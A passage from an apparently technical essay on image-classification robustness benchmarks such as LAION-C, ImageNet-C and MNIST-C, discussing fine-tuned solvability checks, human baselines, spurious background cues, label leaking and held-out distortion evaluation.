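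Later versions of the benchmark dropped the division. In the 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced UAR with UA2, the plain average accuracy over eight attacks at one size each. One likely reason is that each new attack would need its own set of trained networks. UA2 is simpler, but it doesn't show how much better a model could do. The best model they tested, a large DINOv2 transformer, scores 27.7%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 1.6%. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) keeps the older idea in its competitiveness ratio, which can compare a model's result on each attack with the best accuracy on that attack.

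Kaufmann and colleagues checked that people could still read their attacked pictures. Four raters labelled each picture, and the majority answer was right on 91.2% of the attacked pictures and 95.4% of the clean ones. The lowest score for a single attack was 80.2%, on Glitch, where the raters marked 16.0% of the pictures as corrupted or ambiguous. DINOv2's 27.7% therefore leaves much room for improvement. However, OpenAI points out that an attack distorts a picture more when it faces a stronger defence, so the raters' scores may not apply to pictures made against better networks.

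### People as a second test of solvability

A person's score is a lower bound on the Bayes accuracy for the same reason that a model's is. Li and colleagues tested people on LAION-C, mainly to compare them with untuned models.

They recruited 20 university students and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The other 19 each classified 600 distorted pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each person sat in a darkened cabin with their chin on a rest, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Participants first practised on 45 clean pictures and 45 with distortions not used in the test. The main session had ten blocks of 60 pictures, five blocks with one distortion and five with another, so each person saw only two of the six distortions.

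The table compares human accuracy with model accuracy, averaged over the five severity levels. The column for untuned models gives the highest score any of them reached on each distortion.

| Distortion | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | Best untuned model (%) | Fine-tuned ViT-Huge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 93.6 |
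| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 67.4 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 70.5 | 87.7 |

The 55.2% accuracy given for the "best human observer" equals the average of the best human scores on each distortion. It can't be one person's score, because nobody saw all six distortions. The best single untuned model, EVA-G, scores 67.5%, and taking the best untuned model's score on each distortion, as the human figure does with people, gives an average of 70.5%. Either way, the best untuned models are ahead of the best people overall, though people lead on Mosaic and are level with the models on Glitched.

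Luck probably raises the best human scores a little. If the participants were spread evenly, six or seven people saw each distortion. If six equally able people each answered 300 questions at about 50% accuracy, the highest score would be about 4 points above their true accuracy on average, by chance alone. The gap between the best and the average person is 8 points, so part of it may reflect real differences in ability.

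### Why people are not a ceiling

The fine-tuned model beats the best person on every distortion by between 18 and 49 points, so the human score is not an upper limit on what a classifier can do. The experiment's design partly explains the gap. Participants had 2.5 seconds per picture and no practice on the test distortions, while the fine-tuned model trained on more than 336,000 distorted pictures. In their lack of training, participants are closer to an untuned model, although they could get used to a distortion over the course of 300 pictures.

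Human vision also has limits that a network doesn't share. On Luminance Checkerboard, the best person scored 63.4% and an untuned model scored 98.6%. A network receives exact pixel values and can learn to compensate for a square that is too bright, while a person mostly sees a harsh pattern of light and dark. Practice might raise the human score, but nobody has measured by how much.

A study meant to test solvability should give people every reasonable advantage, including plenty of time, examples of the distortion with the right answers, and several raters for each picture. The study by Kaufmann and colleagues comes closer to this. Raters spent about 4 seconds per picture on average and could look up unfamiliar labels, and the study combined their answers by majority vote. At its rate of 5 cents a label, four labels for each of 1,000 pictures would cost only $200. The stricter LAION-C design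 is better for comparing people with untuned models, because neither has trained on the distortions.

### When people and the fine-tuned model disagree

Human and fine-tuned scores together can settle cases that neither settles alone.

| Fine-tuned model | People | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High score | High score | The cell is solvable, and people can recognise the object despite the distortion. |
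| High score | Low score | The cell is solvable. People may lack time or practice, or the model may use cues that they don't notice. |
| Low score | High score | The information is there. The training, or the type of model, is at fault. |
| Low score | Low score | Solvability remains open. |

On average, Glitched is the clearest LAION-C example of a distortion that both people and the fine-tuned model handle well. They differ most clearly on Geometric Shapes, where the best person scores 40.4% and the fine-tuned model scores 89.8%. That distortion is solvable, at least on average, but the human score does not support the idea that the model recognises the object as a person would.

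Human scores are most useful when fine-tuning fails, as it did on the SpookyBench videos. Fine-tuning also fell short on the most strongly blurred and noisy photographs in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017), where people who saw each picture for only a tenth of a second still beat the fine-tuned networks.

On LAION-C, the fine-tuned model and people probably come closest to both failing on Stickers at level 5. The model scores 14.3% there, and the best person averages only 35.7% over all five levels of Stickers. But people and models tend to miss different pictures, so even where both scores are mediocre, the share of pictures that at least one of them can read may be higher than either score.

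Human scores can also make a benchmark look closer to solved than it is. On Vertical Lines, the best untuned model averages 58.2% and the best person 55.3%, so a developer aiming for human accuracy would conclude that models had reached it. But the fine-tuned model scores 93.6% on the same pictures, so untuned models could still gain at least 35 points. At the strongest level, though, Li and colleagues found that people still outperformed every untuned model.

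## When the fine-tuned model succeeds for the wrong reasons

Li and colleagues write that their fine-tuned model probably scores so well by using "un-human-like (or 'spurious') features". A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but is not what the benchmark is meant to test. If most boats in the dataset float on water, blue pixels at the edge of a picture predict "boat" even when stickers hide the boat.

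This matters if you want the score to show whether a model can still recognise the object, because the water isn't part of the object. It doesn't matter if you only want to know whether the distorted pictures still contain any information about the label, because then every feature counts, the water as much as the hull.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned their model to find out how much learnable signal is left, and spurious features don't undermine that result. But they also recommend LAION-C as a test of how well models recognise objects despite unexpected distortion, and it can only test this if the objects are still recognisable. If only the background predicts the label in some cell, an untuned model that scores at chance there has failed to guess the object from its surroundings, which doesn't show that it lacks robustness.

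### Background cues

At level 5, the stickers hide about 92% of the object and the geometric shapes about 93%. Li and colleagues suggest that some untuned models cope with Stickers by using the parts of the background that are still visible. They infer this from how little of the object is left and do not test it directly. Their explanation is plausible because the stickers leave more of the border visible than of the middle, where the object usually is.

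The fine-tuned model scores only 14.3% on Stickers at level 5, so any background cue there must be weak or hard to learn. Its 73.7% on Geometric Shapes at level 5 is harder to explain, because even less of the object is visible. We can't tell from the score whether the model is piecing together the visible 7% of the object or using the background between the shapes.

Networks can use the background of ImageNet photographs to classify them. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked pixels in batches, starting with those that seemed to matter least, to find a small set that still gave a network at least 90% confidence in its original answer. For Inception v3, an image classifier, the set averaged 9% of the picture. In a sample of 1,000 photographs, these pixels clustered along the borders. For a pizza they lay mostly on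 the plate and the table, for a panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were pixels of sky.

The clustering comes partly from the search method. Many different sets of pixels can be enough to classify the same picture, and two search methods that Carter and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 found pixels in different places. So the border often contains enough evidence for a confident answer, but the network may well also use the object when it is visible.

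### The two-class example with a background

We can extend the earlier two-class example to show how a background cue affects the score. After the distortion, the number that describes the object has mean 5 for class A and 1 for class B, with a standard deviation of 2, and the Bayes accuracy is 84.1%. We then add a second number that describes the background, with the same means and standard deviation, and assume that its noise is independent of the object's.

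The best classifier adds the two numbers and answers A if the sum is above 6. The sum has mean 10 for class A and 2 for class B, and its standard deviation is 2√2, or 2.83. Each mean is therefore 4 / 2.83 = 1.41 standard deviations from the threshold, and the accuracy is Φ(1.41) = 92.1%.

If we next erase the object by setting its number to 3 in every picture, the background still gives an accuracy of 84.1%. This is the same accuracy as in the original example, where only the object carried information. An experimenter who saw only this score could not tell whether the object was erased or recognisable.

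The table compares this classifier with one that uses only the object. To erase the background, you set its number to 3 as well.

| Test pictures | Classifier that uses only the object | Classifier that uses both |
|---|---|---|
| Object on its usual background | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Object erased | 50% | 84.1% |
| Background erased | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Object on the other class's background | 84.1% | 50% |

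Erasing the background shows whether the object is still recognisable, and in this case it is. Swapping the backgrounds shows whether a particular classifier depends on them. The object's contribution can't be found by subtracting the background's score from the combined score. The background alone gives 84.1% and the object and background together give 92.1%, a difference of 8 points, but the object alone is as informative as the background.

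### Patterns that people cannot use

Li and colleagues treat "un-human-like" and "spurious" as near synonyms, but a feature can be one without the other. On Luminance Checkerboard, a network may undo the brightness shift in a way that people can't and then recognise a dog by its shape. This method is un-human-like but not spurious, because the network is still recognising the dog. Conversely, people use the water around a boat as a cue all the time, but that cue is spurious in a test of object recognition.

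Some patterns are harder to classify. Carter and colleagues kept 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture, about 51 out of 1,024, and painted the rest a uniform colour. They chose the pixels either at random or by backward selection, which repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal affects a trained network least until only 5% remain. They then used the reduced pictures to test networks trained on full pictures and to train new networks.

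| Network | Full pictures | Random 5%, before training on them | Random 5%, after training on them | Selected 5%, before training on them | Selected 5%, after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.3% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 10.1% | 51.3% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 10.0% | 53.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% |

Four people averaged 19.2% accuracy when they classified pictures reduced to the selected pixels. Guessing gives 10%, and people score about 94% on the full pictures. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns in the dataset that mean nothing to a person.

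The results for random pixels support a modest version of this. Training raises the networks' accuracy from chance to just over 50%, so a random twentieth of the pixels contains learnable signal, much as in the experiment by Hooker and colleagues. It is unknown whether that signal comes from the object or its background, and people were not tested on random pixels. With selected pixels, the networks may instead succeed because the choice of pixels itself reveals the class.

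### Distortions that give away the class

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) studies tests like those of Hooker and colleagues, in which you remove the pixels that a method ranks as important and then retrain the network. In the paper's simple example of what can go wrong, the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good ranking method marks the object, and you paint over it. The painted patch is on the same side as the object was, so a retrained network can still get every answer right.

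The same thing happens with real pictures. Rong and colleagues applied eight ranking methods to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 only on the masks, which are black-and-white maps of which pixels to remove. It reached almost 80% accuracy without any pixel values, compared with 85% for a network trained on full pictures.

They describe the effect with mutual information, written I. If C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the picture after removal, then

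I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is the total information about the class that a retrained network could find in the altered picture. The first term on the right is what the picture adds once the mask is known, and the second is what the mask reveals about the class. The last term is what the mask would still add once the altered picture is known. If you paint the removed pixels one fixed colour, anyone can read the mask off the picture, so the last term is zero and the left side includes everything the mask reveals about the class.

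To reduce the leak, Rong and colleagues filled each hole with a weighted average of neighbouring pixels plus a little noise. A small network that had located single-colour holes almost without error had much more trouble locating these. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that subtracting a pattern from each picture can also leak the class. If the pattern depends on the class, a retrained network can learn to identify the class from the subtracted pattern.

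This leak can't occur with the random removal used by Hooker and colleagues, because I(M; C) is zero for random masks. It could have occurred with their VarGrad-guided removal, but the retrained networks scored so low (10.41%) that the leak can't have been large.

The pixels selected by Carter and colleagues could have the same problem. A network that saw the whole picture chose the pixels that best supported its own answer. The new networks' accuracy is within about a point of the selecting networks' accuracy on full pictures, as you would expect if the pixels' positions encode that answer. Training a network on the positions alone would show how well they predict the answer.

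This risk looks small for most of LAION-C, because Stickers places its patches at random and Luminance Checkerboard always uses the same grid. The tilt of the strokes in Vertical Lines depends on the picture, but only on edges that the distortion is meant to partly preserve.

### Distortions that use the correct label

A distortion can also add information that the picture never contained. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 on pictures altered by the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount:

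altered picture = picture + ε · sign(gradient of the loss for the correct label).

The loss measures how wrong the network is, the gradient shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the loss, and ε is the size of the step on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack needs the correct label to compute the gradient. Kurakin and colleagues compared it with a version that pushes the picture towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. For each version, they trained and tested the network on the same kind of attack.

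| Label used by the attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

When a single-step attack uses the correct label, the trained network does about 10 points better on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. A single step changes the picture in a simple, predictable way that depends on the label, so the network learns to recognise the change and identify the label from it. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the correct label or when it took many small steps.

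With this kind of leak, a fine-tuned model's success doesn't even show that the original label information remains. The attacked pictures are solvable by definition, but some of the information in them comes from the attack.

A fine-tuned score above clean accuracy is therefore a warning sign of a leak. On LAION-C, the fine-tuned model scores slightly above its clean accuracy of 99.2% on Luminance Checkerboard (99.6%) and Geometric Shapes (99.4%), both at level 1. These differences are too small to suggest a leak, and neither score exceeds the 99.8% the model reached on clean pictures before fine-tuning.

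Labels can also leak without this sign. Kurakin and colleagues found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test pictures for a classifier of handwritten digits, although it still made more errors on attacked digits than on clean ones. They counted a label as leaked if the classifier was right when the attack used the correct label and wrong when it didn't. Conversely, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports accuracy above the clean level when the attack had no access to the correct labels, and treats this as a natural result of training on such attacks. So a score above clean accuracy is a reason to look for a leak, but not proof of one.

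### Patches from other photographs

The pieces of ImageNet validation photographs in Mosaic and Stickers often mislead untuned models. GPT-4o labelled one Mosaic picture of a fruit as "butterfly" and explained that many of the small images in it showed butterflies. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o's mistakes on Stickers typically matched the contents of the stickers.

A fine-tuned model has to learn to ignore the patches, and it could do this in two ways. It could learn that a square with sharp edges doesn't belong to the original photograph, which would work with any patches. Or, if the training and test pictures draw on the same patches, it could learn to recognise individual patches that appeared often in training. Li and colleagues don't say where the patches in their training pictures came from, so the second possibility still needs to be tested.

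The mosaic distortion could also let a model succeed for the wrong reasons, because it chooses each patch by colour. If the supply of patches includes the original photograph, the best match could be a piece of that photograph, and the mosaic would then contain intact fragments of the object. A designer can prevent this by excluding each photograph from the patches used for its own mosaic.

### Control tests

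Each of these routes calls for a different test. Li and colleagues report none of the tests below for LAION-C, so these are proposals.

| Test | Procedure | Reassuring result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | Remove the object, apply the distortion, train and test on the results | Near chance | The background gives a usable cue |
| Object only | Put the object on a plain background, apply the distortion, train and test | High score | The object is unrecognisable |
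| Distortion without a picture | Apply each picture's mask, shapes or stickers to plain grey, train and test | Near chance | The pattern of the distortion reveals the class |
| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the labels before applying the distortion, train and test on the shuffled labels | Near chance | The distortion code adds the label to the picture |
| New patches | Build Stickers and Mosaic from unused photographs, test without retraining | Score holds | The model relies on recognising particular patches |
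| Rewritten distortion | Write new code from the description, test without retraining | Score holds | The model relies on quirks of the old code |

As with any low score, a result near chance is convincing only if the training was thorough.

If the background-only test cuts a snake out along its outline, the shape of the hole still reveals the label. It is safer to remove a rectangle of fixed size that covers the object, or to fill the hole with surrounding texture. Training a new model on the backgrounds measures how much label information they contain, while testing the existing model shows how much of that information it uses. But images without an object are unfamiliar to the existing model, so a low score could just reflect that unfamiliarity.

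For LAION-C, I would expect the most useful cell to be Geometric Shapes at level 5.

If a model trained on backgrounds alone scored 60% there, the 73.7% would be poor evidence that the object is recognisable, whereas if it scored only 8%, most of the result would have to come from the visible fragments of the object.

Shuffling the labels and applying the distortion to plain grey catch different faults. Once you shuffle the labels, nothing in the photograph predicts them, so a score above chance has to come from the way you made the distorted pictures. For example, a program that seeds its random number generator with the class number would give every class its own arrangement of stickers. Shuffling would miss the class information leaked by the masks that Rong and colleagues studied, because those masks depend on the photograph, but training on the masks alone exposes it.

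New patches should resemble the old ones in sharpness and colour, because otherwise the change of style could lower the score. ImageNet training photographs not used in the fine-tuning would be a good source. The rewritten distortion should keep the same severity and change only incidental details, such as the thickness of a line or how the program rounds colours.

### Learning the dataset instead of the task

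In text, changing details of the test has shown that a model only seemed to have learned a task. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) re-examined inoculation by fine-tuning, because a model that closes the gap may have learned only shortcuts, like the three rules Liu and colleagues found. Rozen and colleagues built a dataset from sentence templates and controlled how the training and test examples differed.

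One of their tasks was to compare quantities. For example, "The trip took more than 7 days" implies "the trip took more than 2 days" and contradicts "the trip took less than 5 days". BERT, a language model they had already trained on ordinary sentence pairs, scored 39.8%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, it seemed to have learned the task, and with 100,000 it was nearly perfect. No sentence template appeared in both the training and test sets, so by the usual standard the test examples were new.

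Rozen and colleagues then trained the model on numbers from 30 to 49. When they tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples and seemed to have levelled off. Accuracy was much higher on new examples with numbers from 30 to 49. The researchers suggest that the model had mostly memorised which number was larger in particular pairs.

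The same kind of test can also be reassuring. Their other task used pairs such as "she lent Tom the car" and "she lent the car to Tom". The model did about as well with verbs that were absent from its training data as with familiar ones, though it generalized less well from simple sentences to complicated ones.

The equivalent for an image distortion is to change a setting that shouldn't matter, such as the colours of the geometric shapes. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* uses a similar control for Adversarial SQuAD. It shuffles the sentences in each passage, so a model that has only learned to ignore the last sentence loses its advantage.

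### Comparing mistakes with people's

If a model recognises objects as people do, it should tend to fail on the same pictures. Error consistency measures this. For each picture, you record whether the model was right and whether a person was right, and compute

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which the model and the person were both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share you would expect by chance. If the model's accuracy is a and the person's is b, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

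For the untuned models on LAION-C, Li and colleagues give a range of 0 to 0.4 in the text but 0.15 to 0.45 in the figure caption. They conclude that these models use different strategies from people. They report no value for the fine-tuned model, whose strategy is the one in doubt here.

Such a value would need careful interpretation, because κ can't be high when the two accuracies are far apart. The fine-tuned model averages 87.7% and the average person 47.0%. Even if the model were right on every picture that people got right, the model and people would agree on only 59.3% of pictures, against 47.7% by chance, so κ could be at most 0.22. For the untuned model, which averages 57.2%, the maximum is 0.80. κ could therefore fall after fine-tuning simply because the model had become more accurate.

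Pooling easy and hard pictures has the opposite effect. Suppose a model and a person both score 90% at an easy level and 20% at a hard one, and their mistakes within each level are unrelated. Across both levels they agree on 75% of pictures, against 50.5% by chance, so κ is 0.49 even though their mistakes are alike only in being more frequent at the hard level. Li and colleagues say they compared each model with the full list of human responses, so this effect may have raised their κ values somewhat.

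It is better to compute κ separately for each cell and compare it with the maximum that the two accuracies allow. Agreement between two people would be another reference, but LAION-C has only one human response per distorted picture. Even with these references, a low κ wouldn't identify the cue the model uses, because a model that uses the background and one that corrects the brightness of a checkerboard could both disagree with people.

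### Training against spurious cues

You can also try to train a model not to use spurious cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 124 such cues, drawn from questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and the umbrella can lead the model to answer that it is raining. Each cue comes with one original picture and ten generated ones. The benchmark includes only cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

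They fine-tuned two vision-language models on generated pictures for some of the cues and tested them on other cues. The table shows accuracy on ordinary questions and on the original pictures for the held-out cues, where guessing would be right about 41% of the time.

| Fine-tuning data | Held-out cues, Llama-3.2-11B | Held-out cues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary questions, Llama-3.2-11B | Ordinary questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
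|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Pictures with spurious cues | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Both | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Training on some cues clearly helps with others, even though each test set contains only about 25 original pictures. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that models can learn to look past dominant cues in general. They suggest that performance on ordinary questions fell because the models had relied on such cues to answer them.

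The fine-tuned model could also succeed by replacing one shortcut with another. In the training pictures with spurious cues, the most tempting answer is always wrong, so the model could learn to avoid whatever answer the most prominent object suggests. That rule would work on the held-out cues but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is often right.

A solvability check can avoid this by making the cue uninformative instead of misleading. You cut the objects out of the training photographs, paste each one onto a randomly chosen background, and then apply the distortion. In the two-class example, the best classifier for such pictures ignores the background and scores 84.1%, the accuracy the object alone supports. If you build the test pictures the same way, the fine-tuned score becomes a lower bound on what a classifier can achieve from the object. The cut edges must not be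 visible, because they would make the object easier to find than it is in the benchmark.

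## Why the fine-tuned score does not measure robustness

The fine-tuned ViT-Huge averages 87.7% on LAION-C, about 20 points more than the best untuned model. A robustness score is supposed to measure how well a model handles distortions that were absent from its training, but the fine-tuned model trained on the six distortions in the test. Its higher score therefore doesn't mean it is more robust than the untuned model.

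### Held-out images and held-out distortions

The solvability check tests the model on new photographs with the same distortions it was fine-tuned on, so a high score shows ordinary learning from examples. A held-out evaluation keeps both the test photographs and the test distortions out of training.

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) suggests treating robustness as a second learning problem on top of classification. Each kind of distortion used in training is a training example, and each kind in the benchmark is a test example. By this count, ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples and LAION-C has only six, however many photographs they contain.

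Even an untuned model's score is only a rough guide to its accuracy on distortions in general. The untuned ViT-Huge scores between 24.6% and 88.2% on the six LAION-C distortions, with an average of 57.2%. If the six were a random sample of all strange distortions, the 95% margin of error on that average would be about 23 points either way. Li and colleagues instead chose them to be difficult, so the true uncertainty is harder to state. The fine-tuned model wasn't tested on any held-out distortions, as Li and colleagues report its accuracy only on the six it trained on and on clean photographs.

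### Rules on training with the test distortions

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to train on ImageNet and any other data they like, but not on the distortions in ImageNet-C, because fitting those distortions directly would make researchers overestimate a model's robustness. They ask anyone who does train on them to say so clearly. They allow other distortions, such as uniform noise, and the usual cropping and mirroring.

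ImageNet-C's four extra distortions for development are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (drops of rain or mud on the lens) and a change of colour saturation. But speckle noise closely resembles the three kinds of noise in the test. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports that training a ResNet-50 with speckle noise raised its ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 46.4%, a better result than almost every earlier method had achieved. Mintun and colleagues consider the extra distortions too similar to the test to work as an independent check.

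Li and colleagues ask that nobody use LAION-C for training or fine-tuning, except for analysis, so that it keeps its value as a benchmark. Their own solvability experiment falls under the exception. Fine-tuning on LAION-C is also discouraged in its datasheet, because the dataset is small. Taken literally, both statements cover only the LAION-C images. Training on other photographs with the same distortions would spoil the benchmark just as thoroughly, and the published descriptions are detailed enough for others to imitate the distortions. Any ranking should therefore exclude models fine-tuned for the check and later models built from them.

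### One kind of noise left out

The 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues show the difference most clearly. They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 broad classes, such as airplane, bear and truck, and trained ResNet-50 networks on them from scratch. During training, they distorted the pictures at strengths chosen at random from the levels used in the test.

First they trained nine networks for 100 passes each, one on ordinary colour photographs and eight on a single distortion each, including blur, rotation and two kinds of noise. Each specialist beat people by a wide margin on its own distortion where human scores were available. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of noise, so the margin partly reflects the difficulty of their task.

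The specialists did much worse on one another's distortions. Training on one distortion slightly improved scores on a few others and lowered scores on some. The most striking failure was between the two kinds of noise. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

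Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks for 200 passes on uniform noise plus one other distortion. These networks did better than the specialists, including on a few distortions they had not trained on. However, a network trained for 200 passes on uniform noise alone also improved, so the longer training may explain much of the improvement. Finally, they trained two networks on everything except one kind of noise. Both reached high accuracy on all eight kinds of picture they had trained on, but only 11 to 14% on the noise that was left out.

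A specialist's score above 70% shows that the noisy pictures are solvable, while the scores of 11 to 14% measure robustness. If the experiment had tested only the eight distortions in the training set, these two networks would have looked very robust.

### Thirty distortions in, one out

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) ran a larger version of this test on handwritten digits. They began with 31 distortions and kept 15 for the benchmark. They trained a small network on clean digits, then fine-tuned copies of it in several ways. The table shows the accuracy on five of the 15 distortions.

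| Test distortion | Clean digits only (%) | Fine-tuned on the other 30 distortions (%) | Fine-tuned on this distortion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate (moves the digit) | 56.3 | 87.4 | 99.1 |
| Canny edges (keeps only outlines) | 67.2 | 74.0 | 99.1 |
| Zigzag (draws a zigzag line on top) | 91.8 | 96.1 | 99.1 |
| Scale (changes the digit's size) | 96.0 | 85.4 | 99.4 |
| Stripe (inverts a vertical band) | 91.5 | 75.4 | 99.3 |

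Fine-tuning on 30 of the 31 distortions raised accuracy on the one left out from 90.4% to 91.7%, averaged over leaving out each distortion in turn. Fine-tuning on all 31 together gave an average of 98.0%. Training on the other 30 distortions therefore produced 1.3 of the 7.6 points gained when the tested distortion was included, or about 17%.

The average gain is small, but accuracy on some distortions changes a lot, in both directions. It rises by 31 points on Translate, perhaps because the other distortions include rotation and shear, which also move parts of the digit. It falls by 16 points on Stripe, perhaps because the other 30 distortions include inverting the whole picture, and a network that has learned to handle that may go wrong when only a band is inverted.

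All 15 benchmark distortions pass the solvability check easily, with fine-tuned scores of at least 98.6%, but the held-out scores range from 74.0% to 98.8%. No one could predict from the fine-tuned scores alone which distortions would cause trouble. Mu and Gilmer conclude that a benchmark of this kind loses its meaning once models train on its distortions.

### Training helps with distortions that look alike

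To investigate why training on 30 distortions would help so much with one and hurt another, Mintun and colleagues examined how similar the training and test distortions are. They studied data augmentation, a common practice in which training pictures are altered at random so that a model learns from more variety. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, some networks trained on pictures overlaid with shifted copies of themselves. These networks did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, even though they had not trained on it, because overlaid shifted copies look like blur. Networks trained on colour changes showed no such gain.

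To measure similarity, they ran pictures through a network trained without these augmentations and recorded the values in its last hidden layer. For a distortion t, let f(t) be the average change in those values when you apply t to a set of pictures. The distance between a training scheme and a test distortion is then

distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖,

where a runs over many random alterations drawn from the training scheme and c over random draws of the test distortion. The minimum matters because a training scheme may produce something close to the test distortion only occasionally.

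One study trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 augmentation schemes, covering every combination of nine basic image edits. For 12 of the 15 distortions in the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between a scheme's distance from the test distortion and the network's error on it was above 0.6, so schemes closer to the distortion generally gave fewer errors. Brightness was an exception.

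If similarity explains the gains, methods that do well on ImageNet-C should do worse on distortions unlike those in it. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄, from ten such distortions, and set their strength so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would perform about equally well on both benchmarks.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C̄ (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ (points) |
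|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, scores as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C but loses nearly all of its advantage on the new distortions in ImageNet-C̄. AugMix, which combines several chains of ordinary edits, keeps more than half of its gain. So does DeepAugment with AugMix, though it came from a different training run with other settings. Five models that don't depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent increase in error on ImageNet-C̄, which suggests that the new benchmark isn't simply harder.

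A held-out test on LAION-C could fine-tune on five distortions and test on the sixth, in six separate runs. But Stickers uses pasted photographs, as Mosaic does, and covers the object, as Geometric Shapes does. A good score on Stickers after training on the other five might depend on those two, so it would be worth repeating that run with both left out of training.

### Noise training that does transfer

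Rusak and colleagues found that training on noise also helps with other distortions, which seems to contradict Geirhos and colleagues. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. They tuned the noise's standard deviation σ and found that about 0.5 worked best, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The table compares this with a network trained on the five noise strengths that ImageNet-C uses. The noise column is calculated from the published averages, so it is approximate.

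| Noise in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy (%) | Three noise distortions (%) | Twelve other distortions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 27 | 42.3 |
| The five strengths in ImageNet-C | 76.1 | 65 | 45.2 |
| σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 59 | 47.1 |

Training with noise at σ = 0.5 raised accuracy on blur, weather and digital distortions by 4.8 points, with almost no loss on clean pictures. Training at the benchmark's noise levels gave a better score on noise but a worse one on everything else. So even here, the training that best fits the test distortions does not generalise best. Rusak and colleagues seem to have chosen σ by its results on ImageNet-C, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

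Rusak and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues mainly to the severity of the noise, which was far stronger in the earlier experiments. Geirhos and colleagues also trained from scratch and gave their specialists no clean pictures, so those networks may have learned features that work only under heavy noise. Rusak and colleagues started from a network that already recognised objects and kept half of its training pictures clean.

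Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, provide some support for this explanation. They trained networks on each ImageNet-C distortion in turn, with half the pictures clean, and measured how far training on one distortion helps with another. They first divide accuracy on a distortion by clean accuracy. A "gain" is the increase in this ratio over an ordinary network. For distortions A and B,

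overlap = ½ × (gain on B from training on A / gain on B from training on B + gain on A from training on B / gain on A from training on A),

with negative results set to zero. The denominators are close to what the solvability check measures, the improvement from training on the test distortion itself. The numerators measure how much of that improvement you can get by training on something else. An overlap of 1 means that training on either distortion is as good as training on the other.

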